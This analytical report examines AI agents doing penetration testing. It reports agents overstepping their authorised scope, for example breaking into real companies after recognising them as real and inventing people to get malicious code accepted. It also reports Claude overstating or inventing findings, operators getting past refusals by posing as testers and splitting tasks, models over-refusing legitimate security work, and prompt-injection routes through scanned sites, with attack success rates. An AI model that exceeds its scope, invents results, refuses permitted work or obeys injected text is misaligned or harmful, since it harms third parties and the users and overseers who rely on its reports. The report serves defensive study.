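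In some respects, the test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The target was also an office network, and attacking one is a different problem from attacking a website.

An owner with access to the same model could run the same test for the same price, but would then have to act on the result. Wide access therefore probably helps owners who scan often and repair quickly, and leaves neglected sites worse off. Nobody has measured which effect is larger across the web.

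### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The intruders had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

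The intruders' own software connected Claude Code to tools that were mostly free and familiar to penetration testers, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, Claude catalogued the target's services, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them, often for several organisations at once. After a break-in, it collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other internal systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers.

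In one attack that Anthropic describes in detail, Claude scanned a target, found a server-side request forgery flaw, developed an exploit for it, checked that it worked and wrote a report, over one to four hours. A person spent two to ten minutes reading the report and approving the attack. Claude then used the flaw to enter the network and search for administration pages. An authorised tester's agent could have done the same work up to the point of approval.

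Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure measures effort rather than control. People chose the targets, approved each move from scanning to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic inferred the share from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several a second, but did not publish the calculation.

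Claude's training should have led it to decline, so the operators posed as employees of security firms and told it the work was defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The pretence worked because checking a password or listing a server's services is ordinary in an authorised test. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity.

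Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The intruders therefore had to check everything, as an owner would. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Agents from the same year also submitted many false findings on the university network.

Some outside researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their logs. Without them, outsiders could not verify the attribution or the degree of autonomy. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as capable, although it admitted that Claude made up results.

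Later reports make the general pattern more credible, though not the percentages. A witness at a June hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used a multi-agent penetration-testing framework in attacks on Asian technology firms. The ARTEX attacks began by August, and this time the sources included the FBI and several security companies.

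### Agents that left their scope without an injected prompt

In the espionage campaign, Claude attacked the organisations that its operators had chosen. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's own unauthorised actions as a separate route to serious harm. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations and no outsider had planted instructions.

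Most of the disclosed cases came from capture-the-flag exercises run by one testing company, Irregular, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. By mistake, some of Irregular's test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access but set no limits on where the agent could look.

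Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs it could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and broke in, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on.
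- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack on the real internet, then settled on the view that everything was simulated, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, using a password on an exposed debugging page and SQL injection. It stopped after working out that the machine had no connection with the exercise.

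The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The incidents are also relevant to the argument about neglected sites, because Claude used only basic techniques and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, also during an Irregular test. It guessed a password in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real, but by then it had already entered them. Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. It had considered disclosure unnecessary because the companies had suffered no harm,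 according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

Meta disclosed a similar incident and said its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

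Irregular's misconfigured test environment was involved in all four of these disclosures, so they are not independent evidence. Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to a harness and operational failure than a model failure. That is a fair account of how Claude reached the internet, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued the attack.

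AISI's incident in July 2026 had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

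AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did so. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. So text left by earlier agents partly prompted some of the later actions, though no outside attacker had written it.

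AISI then tested the behaviour in simulations to measure safely how often it occurred. The agents could attempt a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack outside its scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and a pre-release GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

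These rates do not predict what a scanning agent would do on an ordinary job, because the models' cyber filters were off and AISI warns that a model may act differently once it notices signs of a simulation. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, since a model may stray less often across many kinds of work but more often in a long hacking exercise. AISI's test is closer to the work a site owner would give a scanning agent.

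Before attacking, Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

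## How models decide whether to scan a target

Even an agent that asks for permission, as Astra often did, has no way to check the answer. An intruder could tell a model, "I own this bookshop, please scan it for flaws," just as the owner could, and could write a letter of authorisation to go with it. A human tester would telephone the shop or insist on a signed contract, but a model usually has only what the person requesting the scan has written.

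A model asked to scan a target can make two kinds of error. It may help someone who has no permission, or it may refuse a legitimate request, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, and 900 of them own the site while the other 100 are intruders. If the model cannot tell them apart and refuses 20% of them, it turns away 180 owners and helps 80 intruders. If its developer trains it to refuse 80%, it turns away 720 owners and helps 20 intruders. Stricter training reduces one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs information about the target or the person asking that the request does not contain.

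### Inspecting the target

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue that current models judge mainly by the request, especially by how it names the target. Such a model may refuse an engineer whose private test copy carries a famous site's name, or attack a live system if the request makes it sound like a test. Under their proposed Cybersecurity Refusal Framework, an agent would first examine the server's headers, security certificate and page content to work out what kind of system it had reached. It would then weigh that together with the user's stated purpose.

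The framework sorts targets into three categories:

- Red targets are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm. The agent should always refuse.
- Green targets are obvious exercises, such as practice servers and dummy sites on the user's own machine. The agent should always accept.
- Yellow targets are all the others, and the decision depends on context.

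A dummy copy of the bookshop on the owner's machine would be green, and the live shop would be yellow. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work is yellow, and they leave the rules for it to be worked out later with policymakers, companies and security professionals. An agent cannot settle yellow cases by inspecting the site alone. It can establish that the bookshop is a live business, but the pages look the same whether the owner or a stranger sent the agent.

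The red category is also debatable. Hospitals and power companies need penetration tests at least as much as bookshops do, and an agent that always refused to test them would leave that work to people and less cautious tools.

### Tests of eight models

Jones and colleagues built a benchmark of 29 challenges, all based on organisations in the red category. Twenty contain a planted flaw of one of nine types, including the four described earlier for the bookshop. The other nine challenges use real, unmodified websites.

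In the simple setting, the agent was given a bare page with one flaw, hosted on the researchers' own equipment. In the realistic setting, it was given an organisation's real website with an extra page, which the researchers hosted themselves and styled to match the rest. On the nine unaltered websites, the researchers let the agent look around and write a plan for testing one feature, but not attack anything.

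The researchers measured how useful each model would be to a security team with the formula

U = P × (1 − R)

where P is proficiency, the share of simple challenges that the model solved, and R is the share that it refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% and had a utility of 74%, so

P = 0.74 / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. The researchers measured proficiency with the page at a local address and refusals with the same page at a real organisation's address. Utility therefore combines two sets of runs and is not a direct count of tasks completed.

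Every page in the simple setting was a dummy, so the formula counts every refusal there as over-refusal and does not penalize a model that never refuses. Jones and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score to a general willingness to do offensive work, and they also consider that willingness a risk.

The table compares the simple setting with the realistic one. For the last column, the researchers stopped each run after the agent fetched its first page, then asked the model whether the site was live or a test.

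| Model | Refused, simple | Utility, simple | Refused, realistic | Recognised realistic site as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | at most 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% | 85% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | at most 5% | 35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | at most 5% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
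| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 0% | 21% | 98% |

Nemotron Super 120B rarely refused, but it solved so few challenges that it was nearly useless. Refusals fell sharply from the simple tasks to the realistic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every simple task and no realistic one, although the realistic pages gave it much better evidence that it was dealing with a live organisation.

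Jones and colleagues wanted agents to inspect the site first and then refuse. In the realistic setting, this happened in only 18 of 800 runs (eight models, 20 challenges and five attempts at each). GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of the 18 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max for three. GPT-5.2 refused in about 49 other runs without looking at the site, so even the strictest model mostly judged by the request.

The models' decisions followed the claims in the request, and requests in the realistic setting contained more claims. The models could not verify any of them. In another version of the realistic setting, the request implied that the site was a test system, and no model recognised it as live more than 15% of the time.

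Recognising a live site did not lead to refusal either. On the nine unaltered websites, GPT-5.1 Codex Max identified the site as live in 98% of checks and never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these tasks and Nemotron 4%, each with a margin of error at least as large as the figure, and the other models refused none. Refusals were probably rare in part because writing a plan is less serious than carrying it out, but Jones and colleagues argue that a person, or a less cautious model, could carry out the plan later.

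When the researchers asked models why they had complied on these nine sites, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that the request had not mentioned. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its decision. The comparison of settings is also weak evidence of cause, because the pages, tasks and requests all changed together.

Compliance in the realistic setting was also not clearly wrong. The request limited active testing to the page the researchers had added, and a human tester with those instructions and a contract would have gone ahead. The 18 in 800 is a failure only if agents should refuse red targets regardless of what the user has said.

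Jones and colleagues ran every model in OpenAI's Codex harness, and other harnesses give models different instructions and tools. They used automated judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models tested, graded the proficiency results. All eight models have newer successors, so the individual rates are out of date.

### Refusals of legitimate security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured refusals in 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer systems. Every request was legitimate, but the three models in the study refused 291 of them (12.2%). The model with the strongest emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, and an open-source model refused 6.6%.

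The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. An explicit statement of authorisation did not remove the difference. The paper concludes that models treat vocabulary as a sign of intent. That seems right for requests containing such words, but it can't explain most of the refusals. If the two groups make up the whole sample, the rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them.

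Practitioners have described similar experiences. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had begun to block work on exploits and vulnerabilities that it had accepted days before. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help explain a malicious installation script from a worm that was targeting Claude Code, and received a policy block. By August, many defenders were finding that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These accounts show that the problem was common, but they come from people with a reason to complain and don't include a refusal rate.

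*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. Its developers wanted refusal rules that preserve a request's value to defenders while limiting its usefulness to attackers, and they asked security experts to write benign, dual-use and malicious examples. Under such a rule, a model might check whether the bookshop's pages encrypt passwords but decline to write a program that copies every invoice.

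Under a content rule, the model still gives the target's owner and an intruder the same answer when they send the same request. But the developer can make the rule strict where a mistake would do the most harm and lenient elsewhere.

### Classifiers and identity checks

Many of the blocks that practitioners encountered came from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic to and from a model for signs of an attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that legitimate security work might suffer. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify that a user has permission to scan a target any better than the model can, but a developer can switch the classifier off for a customer after checking their identity.

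OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives some idea of how much that achieves. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier, which gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers, and a Red tier, which gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI counted how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining extra privileges:

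| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's resistance must have come mainly from its own training. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol may refuse to do penetration testing on live systems even in the Blue tier. An owner who wanted a full test of the live bookshop might therefore pass an identity check and still be refused. These results come from OpenAI's own test, which measures only the model's willingness to help and does not compare people who have permission with people who do not.

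Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, reorganised in October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access covers defensive work, including confirming suspected flaws, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. The program therefore allows, under close review, some of the work that Jones and colleagues think every agent should refuse.

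The bookshop's owner would probably not qualify for Red Team Access. An in-house team must document an established security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for at least a year. If an organisation relies on outside testers, the testing firm should apply. A small firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It then needs separate approval to use Claude for clients, who usually receive finished reports without prompting the model themselves. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

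An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military or intelligence customers. An honest tester can therefore fail verification for reasons unrelated to a particular scan.

The process can be much simpler for individuals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton describes being blocked under the earlier version of the programme and being approved a few days after he applied. He doubted that the remaining limits, such as a ban on writing ransomware, were a hard control.

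These programmes verify a customer's identity much better than they verify what the customer may test. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but this confirmation comes from the applicant. A verified tester could still scan a stranger's online bookshop. Anthropic would know the tester's name and could review the records and withdraw access, which should deter most people. It would not deter someone using a stolen account, so both companies have tightened account security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

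### Proof of control over a domain

A check on the target can cover some of what an identity check misses. A scanning service could give the bookshop's owner a random string to publish in the domain's records or at a set address on the site. Ordinary code would look for the string, and the harness would start the scan only if it was there. An outsider normally can't publish it there, and no model has to judge whether the user is honest. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, use similar checks before issuing certificates.

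Control of a domain is good evidence of permission to scan it, but a person can have one without the other. The shop's site may run on machines that belong to a hosting company whose rules forbid attacks, and the owner's string does not show permission to test the payment company's server. An intruder who has broken into the site could also publish the string. Bug-bounty researchers, by contrast, have permission to test a site that they do not control. For them, a service could check the target against a list of permitted systems published by the company that runs the programme.

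The check for proof of control over a target has to run outside the model. If the agent looked for a statement of permission on a web page, anyone able to write on that page could grant it. The service would also need to repeat the check, because domains change owners. Anthropic's published application requirements do not include proof of control over each target, so a harness or scanning service would have to add it.

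### Restricted releases

Developers can also withhold their strongest systems from most users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model so they could prepare their defences, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's system card describes it as the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The company released Astra broadly but reserved its most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

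In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement introduced a version of Astra trained to find and confirm flaws within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers received it first. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks. The network restriction would stop an intruder who had copied a customer's access key but could not connect from an approved network.

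Large institutions have benefited most from these arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies among those with access to its cyber models. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Neither scheme is aimed at small shops or the independent testers they might hire.

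According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. The objection has some force, since many ARTEX users chose models that showed no guardrails to begin with. It is weaker for the most capable systems, because attackers may not be able to get similar capabilities elsewhere.

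The published figures for these newer models are weak evidence of how well they judge permission. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The claim covers many kinds of requests, but if it also holds for security work, Astra has improved on both errors. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags concern the model's conduct after it has accepted a task.

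International Business Times Australia reports that, in tests without the safety instructions used in deployment, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI produced both figures, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a test environment. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* adds that OpenAI still worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently. The figures measure whether an agent stays within its assigned scope, but a user without permission to scan a target could assign that scope as easily as the target's owner could.

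## How text on a scanned site becomes an instruction

A scanning agent can carry out a stranger's orders even when its user is honest, the account is verified and the scope is written correctly. The stranger has to put text on the target where the agent will read it, and the model has to treat that text as an instruction.

### Where the text enters

The bookshop has many such places, and different people control them. Any customer can write a review, which the shop prints in the body of a page. The shop's staff, or an intruder who has taken over the server, can also put text where visitors don't look, such as in comments in the page's source code, in elements styled so that browsers don't display them, or in the headers sent with each response.

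Some entry points matter more to a scanner than to a shopping assistant. Many network services send a banner, a short text that usually gives the software's name and version. Scanners use banners to look up known flaws, but whoever runs the service can change the text. An error message may repeat part of the request that caused it, or quote a database record that a customer filled in. Security tools also copy text from the target into their results. If the agent runs a tool that lists the title of every page on the target site, an instruction hidden in a title appears in the tool's report.

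*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) adds the agent's stored memory to the list. Text the agent saves there can affect its decisions long after the agent has left the page.

The harness determines how much of a site's text reaches the model. YuraScanner gave its model shortened pages, which would seldom have included a customer's review. But an agent needs the full text to recognise that an invoice belongs to another user, so an agent that can find flaws of this kind is also more exposed to injection.

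### From the page to a tool call

When the owner's agent opens a book's page, the harness adds the page to the model's context, usually with a label showing that a tool returned it. If the model follows an instruction in a review to test another company's server, it requests a tool run against that server. The harness receives a well-formed request with no record of which sentence prompted it, and runs the tool.

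According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can affect which tool the model selects, what values it gives the tool, and how it interprets earlier results. A review might lead the bookshop's agent to open a command line when it only needed to read a page. It might instead change only the address that the agent gives the tool. Or it might describe the invoice flaw as a deliberate feature, so that the agent drops a real finding without making any unusual request.

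The attacker's aim can also overlap with the user's. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes the injected instruction from the attack target, the outcome the attacker wants, and notes that this outcome may include much of what the user asked for. An agent could complete the whole scan as ordered and also send one extra request. Similarly, in shopping tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks against the user succeeded in about half of the runs but mostly left the user's task intact. The attacks' success also depended on how closely the injected aim matched the task and on when the agent encountered the text.

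### Why labels are an unreliable boundary

Developers try to separate instructions from data with role labels, which are markers that software places around each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. They train models to follow the user's text and to treat a tool's output as information. Some harnesses also add a warning that a page's content is only data.

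The labels don't physically separate anything. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a calculation called attention to combine information from them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, point to its formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q contains a query for each token, K contains a key for each token the query can match, and V contains the information available from each of those tokens. The number dₖ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a reviewer's words enter K and V in the same way as the owner's order.

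The formula shows that the model has no built-in barrier, but labels could still work. Labels are tokens too, so training could teach a model to give less authority to text that follows a tool label. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the answer inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only what the labels changed. For a token with internal activity z, they defined

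Userness = P(user | z)

which is the probability that the probe assigns to the user's role. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool labels, as if the text had come from a web page. If the model had gone by the labels, Userness would have fallen to almost zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, and the equivalent score for the tool's role never exceeded 20%. The models apparently judged who was speaking mainly from how the text sounded.

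Ye and colleagues next tested whether this measure predicted successful attacks. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. Across 1,000 attempts, they kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest. Even an unsupported claim about who had written the command could raise the Userness score.

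Labels and training still have some effect. In another of their experiments, ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts against one model and at most 2% against each of the others. When the injected text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In a similar attack on chatbots, an absurd argument worked almost as well as a plausible one, but rewriting the argument in a different style cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

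Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections largely because they recognise familiar attacks, and do not reliably identify where text came from. This would explain how a model can do well on a published set of injections and fail on a new one. The probes covered only four mid-sized open models, so the explanation is less certain for the largest commercial models.

A warning to treat a page as data is also weak because it is one more sentence in the same context as the page. Whoever controls the page can write text that contradicts the warning or imitates the marker that ends the page's text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem developers solve and then move on from.

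### Why scanners are especially exposed

In September 2026, T Y and Nath surveyed penetration-testing agent designs and described three trust boundaries, places where an agent should not automatically trust what crosses. The model boundary lies between the language model and the agent built on it. The context boundary separates trusted instructions from information that arrives while the agent is working. The execution boundary separates the text the model writes from the actions that follow. A hostile review crosses the context boundary when the harness adds the page containing it to the history, and crosses the execution boundary if the model turns it into a tool call.

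T Y and Nath also sort attackers into three tiers by access. Model-level attackers can tamper with training data or model updates. Runtime attackers can influence what the agent reads, such as through a page, a banner or a stored document. Architecture-level attackers can tamper with the agent's tools, its plugins or the messages between its parts. A bookshop customer who writes a review is a runtime attacker. They consider runtime attackers the most realistic threat to agents already in use, because the system the agent is testing is an untrusted source.

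A scanner may be examining a server whose operator wants to mislead it or take it over, whereas most shops want a shopping assistant to succeed because they want the sale. A hostile operator controls every page, header and error message on the server, and can answer the first few requests normally before returning an injection. The risk is lower for a bookshop owner scanning his own server than for a security team that sends an agent to investigate a suspicious site.

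A scanner also has reason to examine text that other agents could ignore. An encoded string in a page's source code is irrelevant to a shopping assistant, but it might be a leaked password or evidence of an earlier break-in, so it makes sense to decode it in a security test. An attacker can therefore disguise an instruction as a finding, and the agent may follow it as part of the test. A model that ignored every strange string would be harder to hijack but would miss real flaws.

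A harmful command may not look out of place either. T Y and Nath use the term "policy proximity" for the tiny difference in meaning that can separate an authorised command from an unauthorised one. A test request to the copy of the bookshop and an attack on its payment company may differ only in the address. A filter for hacking commands would find them throughout a legitimate scan.

T Y and Nath rated 20 agent frameworks for exposure to six categories of attack. For attacks through prompts and other text the agent reads, they rated 15 frameworks High, five Medium and none Low. They based the ratings on published designs and did not attack any frameworks, so the ratings identify possible routes of attack but do not measure how often an attack would work. CAI, a framework for building security agents, was rated High in all six categories. The survey defines High as direct exposure with no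 explicitly reported mitigation, yet CAI's developers had published defences against injection the year before.

### The experiment on CAI

Those defences came from an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning that measured what happens when a hostile site attacks a scanning agent. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI. Rynning, who works at Oracle, had discovered and reported the weakness.

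The researchers set up a web server with hostile pages and told a CAI agent to analyse it. In the attack they describe in most detail, the agent first requested the server's headers, which looked ordinary. It then requested the page, which contained an encoded command presented as information about a vulnerability. The harness had marked the page's content as data, but the agent reported finding a vulnerability and decoded the command. It then prepared to run the command, which would have given the attacker control of the agent's own machine. The researchers intercepted the command at that point, less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

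Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the marker made matters worse because the model treated it as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They report no comparison without the marker, so it may have had no effect. The agent also had instructions to exploit flaws automatically where possible, which made the command on the page look like part of its task.

The full experiment used 14 variants of the attack, with ten attempts at each:

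| Type of attack | Variants | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to run a command | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Encoded command | 4 | 39 of 40 |
| Command assembled indirectly from variables | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| Script written first and run later | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Command disguised with look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 |
| Command run through the Python language | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Instruction hidden in comments or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 |
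| Total | 14 | 128 of 140 (91.4%) |

The paper also claims a success rate of 100%, which is the share of the 14 variants that worked at least once, not of attempts that succeeded.

The researchers then added four layers of guardrails. The agent could run its commands in an isolated environment, and software checked fetched pages for signs of injection and labelled them as external data. Other checks stopped the agent from saving certain scripts and screened the model's input and output. With the guardrails in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay on average.

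The first result is good evidence that a hostile site can take over a scanning agent quickly and in several ways, but weak evidence of how often this would happen across scanning agents. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested one framework and do not name the language model behind it in their results section. They call the attacked systems unprotected but also describe running the attacks with guardrails enabled, so it is unclear which older defences the attacks had to get past. They conclude that current security agents are fundamentally unsafe without comprehensive defences, which goes well beyond what a test of one framework from 2025 can support.

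The score of zero after the changes needs even more caution, because the developers tested the guardrails on attacks that they already knew. A small calculation shows how little 14 variants could establish even in a fairer test. Suppose that they were a random sample of the attacks an adversary might try, and that the guardrails always fail against a share p of those attacks and always stop the rest. Repeating a variant then adds no information, and the probability that the guardrails stop all 14 is

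(1 − p)¹⁴

Guardrails that fail against 19% of new attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 14 variants in a random sample, so a perfect score on such a sample would not rule out a failure rate that high. The real sample was not random, so the result does not support even 19% as an upper limit on the failure rate.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that their protection is fragile. It detects and blocks attacks without removing the underlying weakness, and they expect new model capabilities to make it possible to bypass. They claim a false alarm rate below 0.1%, but this is hard to assess because the results section describes no trial on harmless pages.

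### Adaptive attacks on other web agents

Work on general web agents indicates that attackers gain by adapting their injections. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for injections automatically. The system runs an agent on a harmless task in a simulated set of websites, records its steps and ranks the parts of each page by how likely they are to influence the agent. It then adds hostile text to one of those parts, runs the task again and revises the attack if it fails. An attacker needs a copy of the agent to use such a system, but needs only an ordinary user's access to place the finished text on a real site.

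In the 100 runs covered by the paper's tables, the agent adopted the attacker's aim in 71 and fully achieved it in 44. Comments and replies were the most effective places for the injected text on a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified-advertisements site. On the forum, new posts were buried under others before the agent could read them, while a reply appeared in a discussion it was already following. Customer reviews would be the closest equivalent in the bookshop.

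Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with WASP, an earlier benchmark whose attacks use fixed templates. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%, with 30 runs for each. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose aims that it had already achieved. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that resistance to a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who learns from failures. This limitation also applies to the guardrail test on CAI.

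In three of ten further runs, text on one site led the agent to log in to a different site with stored credentials and delete data there. An attacker could gain similar access through a scanning agent that holds passwords for several systems.

The agent's design also affected the results. On the code-hosting site, an agent with a single reasoning loop achieved the attacker's goal in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 7 of 15 for an agent that divided the work between a planner and a browser operator. The planner was told only whether each step had succeeded, so it could not detect that the operator had departed from its task. Scanners that delegate work to sub-agents may have the same weakness if their supervisors receive equally brief reports.

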